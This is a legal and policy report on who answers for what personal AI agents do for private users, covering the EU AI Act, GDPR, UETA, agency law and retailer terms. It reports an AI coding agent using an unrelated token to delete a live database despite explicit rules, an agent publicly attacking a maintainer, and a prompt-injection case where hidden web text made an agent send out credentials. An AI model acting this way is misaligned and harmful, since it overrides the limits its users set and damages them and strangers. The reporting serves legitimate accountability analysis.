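# Personal AI agents acting for private individuals: who is accountable, and what technical safeguards can do

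## What personal AI agents do, and where the rules on AI use stop

A personal AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a private person (the user), such as buying, booking, messaging or paying, without the user approving each step. These agents grew out of chatbots and have spread quickly. OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers, had a claimed user base of more than three million by April 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026).

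Agents make mistakes, and thieves can hijack them. People disagree about who should be responsible when an agent orders the wrong goods, insults a stranger or gives away a password. Some would hold the user responsible for setting the agent to work. Others would hold the company that supplied it responsible, or the banks and shops that can block agents. Others expect technical controls, such as spending limits and signed proof of what the user allowed, to prevent most of these disputes.

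Most laws written specifically for AI bind businesses and public bodies. A private person who sends an agent shopping has almost no duties under them.

### How an agent works

The core of an agent is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot buy anything on its own. The software around it supplies tools, which are small functions for opening a web page, searching an inbox, filling in a form or calling a payment service. The software sends the model the user's request and a list of these tools. The model returns the name of a tool and the inputs for it. The software runs the tool and sends the result back to the model as more text. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software reaches a limit.

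To act on someone's accounts, the agent also needs credentials: passwords, the session files that keep a browser logged in, a stored card number, or API keys (long codes that identify one program to another). The software keeps these where the loop can access them, so anyone who gains control of the loop can use them too.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) more formally describes an agent as a system that breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. The ability to change things outside itself matters most for accountability, because an agent can do damage, for example by sending money, before anyone has checked its decision, while a chatbot's bad answer does none until a person acts on it.

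The loop has a weakness that recurs in the recorded incidents. Everything reaches the model as text, including web pages and emails that strangers wrote. An attacker can therefore plant text that an agent will read and treat as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes a case in which an attacker hid instructions in a web page. An agent browsing the page for its user followed them and sent the user's login credentials to an outside server.

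### Three forms, and one pair of shoes

Who runs the software varies, and with it the list of people one might hold to account.

A provider-hosted agent runs on the servers of the company that supplies it, the agent provider. The user logs in, connects some accounts and types a request. The company can see what the agent does, quickly change how it behaves and switch it off.

A shop or platform may own the agent instead. For example, a marketplace's shopping assistant finds goods and places orders for the customer, but the marketplace earns money from what the customer buys.

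A self-hosted agent runs on the user's own computer or on a server that the user rents, usually from open-source software such as OpenClaw. The model generally runs elsewhere. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenClaw and the hidden dangers of agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which a locally run program connects to a powerful model, gets access to email and files, and gains extra abilities through "skills", add-ons that other users write. No company oversees the whole system. The user picks the model, the add-ons and the permissions, and often has a contract only with the firm that sells access to the model.

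Suppose a user asks her agent for running shoes under €120, delivered by Friday. The agent software sends the request to a model. The model calls a search tool, processes three product pages and a review site, and selects a shop. An add-on fills in the order form with her address and stored card. The shop's payment processor sends the charge through the card network to her bank, which approves it. A carrier then delivers the shoes.

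Buying this one pair of shoes involves ten parties: the user, the agent provider, the developer of the model, the author of the add-on, the review site, the shop, the payment processor, the card network, the bank and the carrier. The shop is the counterparty, the party with whom the user's agent deals. A counterparty can also be a person or another agent. If the agent tells the carrier to leave the box next door and passes on the neighbour's phone number from the user's address book, it also affects the neighbour, who is a third party, meaning someone who never agreed to deal with the agent or its user.

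Some of these parties can be the same, depending on the form of agent. A shop that offers its own agent is both the agent provider and the counterparty. With a self-hosted agent, the role of agent provider may belong to a group of volunteers who publish code, and perhaps partly to the user herself.

### The private user under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the broadest AI law in force, divides duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer, under Article 3(4), is any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is part of "a personal non-professional activity". Recital 13, in the Act's explanatory preamble, repeats this definition and adds that use of a system "may affect persons other than the deployer".

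Article 2(10) also exempts natural persons from the obligations of deployers when they use AI for "purely personal" and non-professional activity. The drafting is odd, because the definition of a deployer already excludes such people. Our shoe buyer is therefore a user in the everyday sense but has no role under the Act.

Whether someone who uses an AI agent is a deployer under the EU's AI Act depends on whether the activity is professional. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an activity is professional if a person regularly draws an economic benefit from it, or if it belongs to a trade, a business or freelance work. Someone whose agent buys one concert ticket is therefore outside the Act, while someone whose agent buys and resells tickets every week is a deployer. A freelancer who uses one agent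 for both the family calendar and client invoices would, on this reading, move in and out of the Act's scope several times a day. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, say the exclusion of private use is meant to keep the law out of the home, where enforcement would invade privacy, probably out of proportion to the harm. They compare the exclusion to the rules that let people keep an address book or copy music for themselves. They also acknowledge that private use can hurt other people, and they call the lack of any duty to disclose the use of a personal AI to answer messages "a serious gap".

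The table shows which duties do not apply when the user is a private person. The dates reflect the amendments the EU made in July 2026.

| Duty under the AI Act | Who carries it | When the user is a private person | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI (Article 50(1)) | Provider | Stays with the provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form (Article 50(2)) | Provider | Stays with the provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
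| Tell people about emotion recognition or biometric sorting (Article 50(3)) | Deployer | Falls away | 2 August 2026 |
| Label deepfakes and certain texts on public matters (Article 50(4)) | Deployer | Falls away | 2 August 2026 |
| Support AI literacy among staff (Article 4) | Provider and deployer | Falls away for the user only | 2 February 2025, in softer form since July 2026 |
| Duties on the use of high-risk systems | Deployer | Fall away | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
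| Design and risk-management duties for high-risk systems | Provider | Stay with the provider | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The most important duty for agents today is in Article 50(1) of the AI Act. The European Commission reads it as covering agents that make bookings, handle correspondence, negotiate or buy. Such agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". This partly closes the gap that Constantino and van der Linden found, because it makes the company that builds the agent responsible for disclosure, not the user. A provider that breaches Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

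The duty has three limits. First, Article 50(1) requires only that people be informed they are dealing with AI; the part about naming the person behind the agent comes from the non-binding guidelines. Second, the duty protects human beings, so it does not cover exchanges between machines whose output no person is meant to see. An agent that buys shoes through a shop's automated checkout, for example, may never have to disclose that it is AI. Third, if the agent drafts a message that the user properly reviews and sends herself, the recipient need not be told that AI was involved.

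### Would a business user carry more?

For shopping, at least, the personal-use exclusion makes little difference, because a business doing the same thing would not face heavy regulation either. Most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems, which are those that serve as safety components of regulated products or work in listed areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Deployers of high-risk systems must, for instance, tell workers and their representatives before using one in the workplace, and inform people when it plays a part in decisions about them (*Obligations on deployers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing).

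A small firm whose agent orders printer paper does none of this, since the agent doesn't read emotions or make deepfakes. The remaining duty is to support AI literacy among staff, and since July 2026 the firm no longer has to ensure any particular level of literacy.

In draft guidelines of May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues summarise, the Commission proposed to treat general-purpose AI systems as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the other materials suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A narrow shopping agent would still not count as high-risk, but a general assistant that could also sift job applications might. Its provider and any business that deployed it would then face the heavier duties for high-risk systems, while the private user would remain exempt.

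The EU has also postponed those heavier duties, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas of use and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

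### Can a hobbyist be a provider?

Article 2(10) removes the obligations of deployers but not those of providers. A natural person can be a provider, whether or not anyone pays for the system, so people who assemble their own agents might have provider obligations.

The case for treating the hobbyist as a provider is that the definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The European Commission gives the example of an organisation that develops a chatbot in-house and runs it for its own use under its own name. Nothing in the wording obviously excludes an individual programmer who does the same. The programmer would then have to make sure that the agent discloses to the people it writes to that it is an AI.

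However, most self-hosters develop very little. They install someone else's program, connect it to someone else's model, and choose some settings. The Commission's example of a user who becomes a provider is a company that modifies a system, say with new training data, and then puts it into service under its own name. That example is a poor fit for an agent whose name only its owner sees. The Commission's definition probably covers someone who publishes a reworked version for others to use, but not someone who only installs and configures an agent. But the examples that accompany the definition are all companies and public bodies, so it is unclear how it applies to hobbyists.

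The answer matters for open-source projects as well as for the small number of people who program agents at home. The Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its rules, but not from Article 50. The Commission does, however, exempt the makers of open-source components that are not themselves AI systems, in whole or in part. A project like OpenClaw could argue that its code is only a component until someone adds a model. If a court accepted that, only the user would have completed an AI system, and there might be no provider of the agent to hold to the disclosure duty. I do not expect the argument to succeed, because software whose whole purpose is to run an agent looks like at least part of an AI system, but no court has ruled it out.

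### What the Dutch authority did about OpenClaw

On 12 February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned the public about OpenClaw and similar agents. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported the details. About a fifth of the available add-ons appeared to contain malware that steals logins or cryptocurrency. Attackers could use prompt injection to take over linked Google, Facebook or Apple accounts, and some flaws let them run commands on the computer remotely. The authority urged people and organisations to keep such agents off any machine holding sensitive data, and asked parents to check whether their children had installed one.

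It also called for clarification that agents like OpenClaw fall under the AI Act, so that regulators could keep unsafe ones off the market, but it imposed no fines or bans. The Commission's July guidelines provided part of that clarification by confirming that Article 50 covers agents, including open-source ones. But Article 50's duty to disclose does not make an agent safe, and the Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements apply to high-risk systems.

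The Dutch government backed the warning. In written answers to parliament, *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, State Secretary Aerdts (2026) advised great restraint with experimental agents and named as one risk that it becomes less clear who is responsible for what an assistant does. Asked whether the existing rules suffice, Aerdts pointed to the high-risk requirements, the disclosure duty and the duties on developers of the most capable models, all of which fall on someone other than the private user.

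### Data protection and the household exemption

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar exception in Article 2(2)(c), for natural persons who handle personal data in a purely personal or household activity. The shoe buyer can keep her neighbour's number and have her agent look it up without being accountable under the GDPR. The exception does not cover companies that supply the means for such activity, so an agent provider that handles the neighbour's data must still comply.

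The Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, published web pages about herself and eighteen colleagues, which mentioned one colleague's foot injury. In 2003 the Court held that publishing information on the internet, where an indefinite number of people can read it, falls outside private and family life. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, mounted a camera after attackers repeatedly broke his windows. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the house opposite. In 2014 the Court held that surveillance covering even part of a public space is not purely personal. However, a homeowner's interest in protecting his family and property can still help to justify it.

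Both judgments concerned the GDPR's predecessor, which had the same exemption. Applied to agents, they suggest that the exemption covers a user whose agent sorts her inbox, but probably not one whose agent posts about a named person on a public site. It is harder to say how the Court would treat a user who never asked for the post, since Lindqvist wrote her pages herself. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority told individual users they remain responsible under the GDPR, but for most of them that is true only when their use falls outside the exemption.

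The two laws can therefore treat the same post differently. The European Commission treats a private person who spreads deepfakes on social media as outside the AI Act's deployer duties. But if the post shows a recognisable person and anyone can see it, the GDPR may well apply to whoever posted it.

### Guidance outside Europe

Voluntary guidance elsewhere has also started with organisations. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how to identify agents and establish what they may do. The paper covers agents working inside organisations first and leaves those of individuals for later. This order is practical because a company already keeps a directory of its staff and systems and can add agents to it. A private person's agent comes to a shop from outside, and no such directory lists it.

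Singapore's framework for agentic AI, also from 2026, advises organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, on how to limit the agents' powers and keep people accountable for them. Someone running OpenClaw on a laptop at home could follow much of this advice, but has no compliance department to implement it and no regulator checking whether it is followed.

### Who bears the harm

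The European Commission notes that the personal-use exclusion does not affect other EU and national law. Private users are still subject to contract, negligence, payment and criminal law, and suppliers are still subject to product liability. The exclusion removes a set of duties that apply before anything goes wrong, and how much their absence matters depends on who is harmed.

The user bears many of the harms, such as receiving the wrong shoes, overpaying for a flight, losing an inbox or having a password stolen. Some result from attacks and others from the agent's bad judgement. Gardhouse and colleagues recount a test in which an Anthropic model ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices. It lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A household would find such losses harder to absorb than a newspaper would. The AI Act's deployer duties would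 do little to protect users here, because the duties would fall on the users themselves, who need a sound product or a refund instead.

People and businesses that deal with an agent face cancelled orders, disputed payments and promises that the user later disowns. A large shop can protect itself by adjusting its terms or prices, or by blocking agents. Someone selling a second-hand bicycle privately has fewer defences and may not know that the buyer's messages come from software, so the disclosure duty in Article 50(1) gives them some protection.

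Third parties have the least protection. They include the neighbour whose number the agent passed on, the friends whose private messages are in a hijacked inbox, and the volunteer software maintainer whom an OpenClaw agent attacked in a published article in February 2026 after he rejected its code. They have no contract with the user or the agent provider, have no chance to refuse to deal with the agent, and may not know whose agent was involved.

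A single incident can also cause losses in more than one of these groups. If a thief hijacks the shoe buyer's agent and spends her money, she bears the loss at first, though a refund may pass it to her bank or the shop. If the thief then writes to her friends from her own address asking for a loan, friends who send money lose it too.

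## The view that the user should answer for what the agent does

On this view, a person who has an AI agent buy shoes is as responsible for the purchase as if she had bought them herself. She chose the agent, set its task, connected her card and gets the shoes. She also decided how much freedom to give it, and could have told it to ask before paying or given it a prepaid card with €120 on it. The shop had no part in those choices. It received an order with a name, an address and a valid card, but never saw the agent's instructions, so it cannot check whether the agent followed them.

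Shops also need to know that an order binds someone. If a user could disown any purchase her agent misjudged, she could keep a concert ticket when its resale price rose and blame the agent when it fell. Shops would pass the cost of disowned purchases on to other customers, or refuse agents altogether. A private seller who had turned away other buyers for a second-hand bicycle could not pass on the loss.

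The argument is strongest for purchases. It is weaker when an agent harms a stranger, who wants compensation but has no contract to enforce. Most of the law that supports the view concerns contracts.

### Contracts that no person reviewed

The main US statute here, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), predates language models by two decades. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws issued it in 1999 as a model for state legislatures, and every state except New York has adopted it. It defines an electronic agent as a program, or other automated means, that someone uses "independently to initiate an action" or to respond to electronic records without an individual's review. The drafters had in mind a bookseller's website that confirms orders and a car maker's computer that reorders parts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes the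 definition as broad enough to cover today's shopping agents.

Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent and a human can also form one. So the shoe order is a contract even if the buyer was asleep and the shop's checkout was fully automated. In their official comments, the drafters explain that the contract does not fail for lack of human intent, because the intent comes from programming and using the machine.

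Under Section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), an electronic record belongs to a person if it was that person's act. The comments count the acts of her electronic agent as her own, as when a computer issues a purchase order because stock is low. The drafters allowed for evidence of fraud or forgery, and noted that a security procedure might help a shop answer a claim that a hacker intervened. Prompt injection falls between an agent's ordinary order and a hacker's intervention, because the user's own agent sends the order with her real credentials but at a stranger's direction. UETA leaves that problem to other law.

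The drafters called the electronic agent a tool, and reasoned that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results because it "has no independent volition of its own". They assumed that the program acts only within its preset programming. They also foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs that learn and devise new instructions, and wrote that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. An agent that picks a shop and an add-on from a one-line request is closer to that later kind of program. The drafters gave courts no direction on what should follow, so their comments do not release the user. But their reasoning about tools fits her agent less well than it fitted the car maker's computer.

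### When the user can undo the order

Section 10(2) gives an individual an express right to undo a mistaken order, and a contract cannot take that right away. It applies if she made the error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" and that agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. She must promptly notify the other side, return the goods or destroy them as instructed, and not have used or benefited from them.

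Lawyers disagree about how this section applies when the user's own agent made the mistake. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Diana Stern, a lawyer, and Dazza Greenwood, a researcher affiliated with Stanford's CodeX centre, take a broad view. They imagine a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, and argue that the customer can reverse such a purchase if the agent offered no way to prevent or correct the error, whatever the provider's disclaimers say. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the section in much the same way.

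The wording does not fit that case well. The individual must have made the error, and the electronic agent must be someone else's. A user whose agent orders 100 mugs when she asked for one has made no error, and the agent is her own. The official comments support this narrow reading. The drafters limited the right to cases of human error and classed a mistake by the electronic agent as a "system error". They left system errors to any security procedure the parties had agreed on, and otherwise to the general law of mistake.

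One can argue for the broad reading when a company hosts the agent. Because the company runs the software, a court could call it the company's electronic agent and treat a user's careless instruction as an error in dealing with it. State wording may matter too. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record* keeps the phrase "electronic agent of another person", while the copy of the *Maine Statutes* from Counsel Stack, a legal research service, has "of a person". If Maine's official text matches that copy, a user there could more easily argue that the section covers her own agent.

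Even so, the user would be undoing a sale by the shop because of a flaw in another company's product. The drafters wrote for a deal between two parties, in which the seller runs the machine and the right to undo gives the seller a reason to add a confirmation screen. A shop cannot add one to somebody else's agent. A self-hosted agent would make the result even stranger, since a user who had switched off confirmations could undo her purchases because the agent had not asked her to confirm them.

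The table compares the two readings for an order of ten pairs of shoes by a user who wanted one.

| What happened | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| The user typed 10 into the shop's own assistant, which gave her no chance to correct it | She can undo the order | She can undo the order |
| The user typed 10 into her own agent, which ordered without checking | Law of mistake | She can undo the order |
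| The user typed 1 and her own agent ordered 10 | Agreed security procedure, if any; otherwise law of mistake | She can undo the order |
| Her agent showed her an order for 10 and she approved it without reading | Law of mistake | Law of mistake |

The text better supports the narrow reading. However, the comments do not bind courts, and Stern and Greenwood themselves call the effect of these provisions largely untested. Their reading would give agent providers a good reason to build in a review step, but it would also leave many unreviewed purchases open to reversal. Stern and Greenwood ask whether any such purchase is final before the user has had a chance to review it, and how long the user should have to do so.

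Another part of section 10 may be more useful to users. The comments describe a buyer who orders 100 widgets and whose own computer system changes the order to 1,000. Under section 10(1), the buyer can avoid the altered order if buyer and seller had agreed on a procedure to detect such changes, only the buyer followed it, and the seller would have detected the change by following it too. A shop might agree to compare each order with a signed record of what the user allowed. If it then skipped the comparison, the user would have a claim that does not depend on whose agent made the error.

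Without such an agreement, she must rely on the law of mistake, whose requirements are stricter. As Stern and Greenwood summarise it, the mistake must concern a basic assumption of the contract and have a material effect that hurts her, and she must not bear the risk of it. The other party must also have known or had reason to know of the mistake, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, meaning extremely one-sided or unjust. In their example, an agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. A French hotel would normally have no reason to suspect a mistake, but it might if the agent had left a note about the conference in Texas. Stern and Greenwood leave open whether people accept the risk of such errors just by using an agent known to make them.

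The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), deals with surprising behaviour more directly. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. This would protect a user whose agent ordered 1,000 pairs of shoes for a small flat, but probably not one whose agent chose the wrong colour. The model law applies only where a legislature has enacted it.

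### Instrument or agent

In agency law, an agent is a person who can create legal relations between someone else, the principal, and third parties. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the two main sources of that power. An agent has actual authority when the principal grants it, expressly or by implication. An agent has apparent authority, which the paper calls ostensible, when the principal's own words or conduct suggest to a third party that the agent has authority, and the third party reasonably relies on that.

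Suppose the shoe buyer sends a friend to the shop with her card and a limit of €120, and the friend buys boots for €300. The friend had no actual authority to spend that much. If the buyer had told the shop that her friend could choose anything, apparent authority would still bind the buyer. Otherwise the shop would have to pursue the friend. The buyer could also ratify the purchase, for example by wearing the boots once she knew the price.

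US lawyers have usually declined to treat software like a friend acting on the user's behalf. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, because only a person can be a principal or an agent. If the program malfunctions, the legal consequences for the user are the same as if any other instrument had malfunctioned, even if neither she nor the designer anticipated it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit gives a practical reason in *Agentic AI Part II*: software cannot pay damages or appear in court.

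This makes the law stricter for the user than if she had sent the friend. She could then argue that he exceeded his authority, and the shop could recover from him. If the software is only her instrument, the €120 limit does not affect the shop's claim, and she owes €300 unless the law of mistake helps her.

Courts may still borrow from agency law. Frankfurt Kurnit expects them to ask whether the human behind the system expressly authorised the act, whether the other side reasonably believed it was authorised, and whether the human ratified it afterwards. The second question is hard to apply to software, because a user who gives her agent a saved login and a card without a limit appears to grant it wide authority, but the shop sees only the order. To show apparent authority, the shop would have to point to something she did that it knew about, such as approving the agent in her account settings.

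Several scholars use agency law to think about AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) combines it with the economic theory of principal-agent problems to analyse what can go wrong when people delegate to software. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) observe that computer scientists and lawyers both struggle with under-specification, the gap between what a person asks for and what she wants. For example, a request for running shoes under €120 leaves open whether a refurbished pair will do. With a human agent, the doctrine of implied authority covers some of these gaps. Desai and Riedl (2026) later argue that software design, particularly how work is divided between a user's program and a remote server, can address several of the law's concerns in ways arguably stronger than the discipline the law imposes on human agents. For example, a server can refuse a €300 order,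 whereas only the threat of a lawsuit deters a friend entrusted with a payment card from placing it.

The company that supplies the agent, by contrast, is a legal person, so it can be the user's agent in the full legal sense, with limits on its authority and money to pay if it exceeds them. Stern and Greenwood assume this arrangement in their Paris example.

### Target's terms

Shops can assign responsibility in their own terms without waiting for courts to choose between these theories. The US retailer Target did so in its *Terms & Conditions* (2026), updated on 22 March. A customer may let an approved AI agent sign in to her account, fill a cart, place orders and start returns. Target treats whatever the agent does "within the scope of your approved permissions" as authorised by her. She must review the agent's activity and promptly report anything she believes she did not authorise, and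 she can revoke its access at any time. Target disclaims responsibility for the agent's conduct and does not guarantee that the agent will act as she intends.

Press coverage treated this as a blow to customers. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Target's new AI policy delivers a blow to shoppers*, a shopper whose agent orders the wrong size shirt is still responsible for the purchase. That is correct in the sense that the order counts as hers. But the section on agents doesn't remove the ability to return goods, and it expressly allows for agents that start returns.

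Responsibility is harder to settle when an agent exceeds its permissions. The sentence about scope suggests that the customer is not responsible. But a later sentence covers purchases by an agent "that you have authorized", and those words could describe either the purchases or the agent. If they describe the agent, a customer who approved it once would be responsible for every purchase it made. Target promises to judge disputes by the permissions in force at the time, evidence of authorisation, account protections and applicable law, which fits better if the words describe the purchases. Courts may have few chances to decide, since the terms send most disputes to individual arbitration.

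Self-hosted agents do not get this treatment. Target prohibits any agent it has not approved, and separately makes customers responsible for all activity under their account or password. Someone who sends OpenClaw to Target's website with her own login therefore breaks the terms, and may also be responsible for any order the agent places.

### The FTC chairman's position

Public officials have also refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, though chiefly to stop companies from using the idea as an excuse. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he objected to describing AI agents in human terms. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson said nobody asks what to do about a tool when someone tells it to do something and it obeys. He added that "audit trails tell the real story".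 Brinsa (2026) writes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Ferguson was answering AI companies that had claimed their systems escaped human control, when by his account the logs showed the systems doing what they had been told.

If the software is a tool, a human being is to blame for what it does, but that leaves open which one. The user tells a shopping agent what to do, but the company wrote its standing instructions, chose its tools and decided when it asks for confirmation. Ferguson's targets were companies. Days after his remarks, the FTC opened an investigation of the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, as Ruberry (2026) reported on 30 September in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*.

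Part of Ferguson's record favours holding users responsible. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a writing service that could generate fake customer reviews. As Brinsa recounts, he argued that a supplier of a product with lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use it to break the law. By that logic, a user who tells her agent to post fake reviews should answer for them herself. The argument is much less helpful for deciding whether a user should answer for harm that results from a lawful instruction. Brinsa also cautions that Ferguson's remarks reflect an instinct about enforcement and that no rule or court decision backs them.

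California has put a similar idea into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant cannot argue that the harm was the AI's own doing, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). This applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system, which includes private users as well as companies. The law removes one defence but creates no new liability, so a person who sues a user must still prove the rest of the case, such as a lack of reasonable care.

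### Terms that nobody negotiated

Users rarely read the terms they accept from a shop or provider, and they cannot change them. If the terms put every loss on users, users have agreed to bear the risk only by clicking a button. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that disclaimers putting all responsibility on users may fail in US courts as unconscionable. Frankfurt Kurnit adds that contracts cannot always override statutory duties or remove the basic duties of care owed to third parties. Such third parties, like the neighbour whose phone number an agent gave away, never agreed to any terms.

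European consumers have more protection. Under EU law, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to her detriment. She can also withdraw from most online purchases within fourteen days without giving a reason. The shoe buyer can therefore return the shoes whoever was at fault, which matters more to her than any theory of agency. The right to withdraw does not cover flights, hotel bookings for fixed dates or concert tickets, which are among the purchases people most like to delegate. Separate refund rights under payment law depend on whether she authorised the payment.

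These protections limit what the user must answer for, but they do not refute the view. Someone who holds it can accept that the order binds the user and still favour generous returns, like those shops already give customers who order the wrong size themselves.

### Conduct the user could not foresee

The case for holding the user responsible assumes that she meaningfully controls the agent. *Acting with AI* (2026) questions this assumption for harm caused over many steps, where the user may not have fully chosen the harmful path and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. The paper distinguishes three kinds of interaction: pure tool use, joint planning by human and system, and "autonomous drift". Calling the agent an instrument fits pure tool use well but fits drift badly, because the user may have learned of the harmful step only after the agent took it.

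In April 2026, according to Brinsa, a coding agent was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, when it hit a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database in about nine seconds. The company had given the agent explicit safety rules that prohibited this, but had left the token within its reach. A household is likely to make the same mistake, since finding every password stored on a laptop takes far more knowledge than writing "don't delete anything". Experiments can test whether ordinary users are able to supervise agents well enough to catch such steps.

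Outside influence weakens the assumption further. A provider can steer an agent towards sellers that pay the provider, and an attacker can redirect the agent altogether. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* observes that hidden steering by providers does not match the clean delegation from principal to agent that agency law presumes. A user whose agent passes over a cheaper pair of shoes because another shop paid for placement did not choose that result and does not gain from it.

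Defenders can reply that contract law has never required people to foresee every result. A shopper who misreads a label is usually still bound by the purchase, and the shop is even less able than the user to predict what her agent will do. This reply is persuasive in a dispute between user and shop, provided the shop had no reason to suspect a mistake. It does not apply to claims by strangers. A neighbour who sues for negligence must normally show that the user failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Running an experimental agent on a computer full of other people's private messages, after a public warning from a regulator, might well be negligent, while asking a mainstream agent to buy shoes would not be. Employers are liable for the wrongs of even careful, well-chosen employees, but courts would have to extend that rule to software, which is neither an employee nor a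 person.

### Users who cannot pay

Even when a user is clearly liable, a court judgment won't compensate the victim if the user can't pay it. An agent given a €120 task can do damage far greater than that, for instance by sending a defamatory message to thousands of people or helping a thief get into a friend's bank account.

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it affects behaviour as well as compensation. A person who can lose at most €2,000 has no financial reason to guard against the part of a loss above that sum, so she may take too little care or use a risky product too readily. Stricter liability rules don't change this, because she still can't lose more than €2,000.

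Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy for cars, and it works because the state registers each vehicle and can check that it has a policy. Nobody registers a program on a home computer, and an insurer would struggle to price the risk when the owner can change the model, the add-ons and the permissions in an afternoon. A company that hosts agents for millions of users could buy one policy and spread its cost across their subscriptions.

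## The view that the company supplying the agent should answer

A company that hosts shopping agents can prevent their mistakes more easily than its customers can, because it controls how the agents work and sees the same mistake happen to many people. Those who want the company to pay argue that the law should put a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent the next loss.

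Suppose an agent orders the wrong quantity in one purchase out of 5,000, and each mistake costs €80. A user who makes fifty purchases a year would see this mistake about once a century. A provider with a million such users would see 10,000 a year, enough to find the cause, and they would cost €800,000 in total. If the provider had to pay, it would readily spend €200,000 on a fix. Until the fix worked, it could cover the losses by charging each user 80 cents a year. If users bear the losses, the provider gains from a fix only to the extent that mistakes drive customers away.

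The argument applies to the agent's mistakes and to attacks the provider could have blocked. It is much weaker for harm the user asked for, such as fake reviews.

Providers' contracts currently make users bear the risk of relying on the product. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that all four did this through accuracy warnings, disclaimers and caps on liability. None accepted a duty to put the user first, and paying for a premium tier generally did not change this.

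Two kinds of law could move the cost to the provider despite such terms. A duty of loyalty would require the provider to run the agent in the user's interest rather than its own. Product liability would make the provider pay for certain kinds of damage from a defective agent, even if the provider had taken care.

### When the provider profits from the choice

Riedl and Desai give the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys the $450 one because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The user may never find out, since she sees only the offer the agent picked.

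*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, discusses Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent, which buys goods from other websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. Amazon introduced the agent in April 2025 and in May 2026 made it part of "Alexa for Shopping", which draws on the user's full shopping history. According to the brief, Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives. This is evidence that Amazon has an incentive to steer shoppers toward its own products, but it does not show that Amazon does so.

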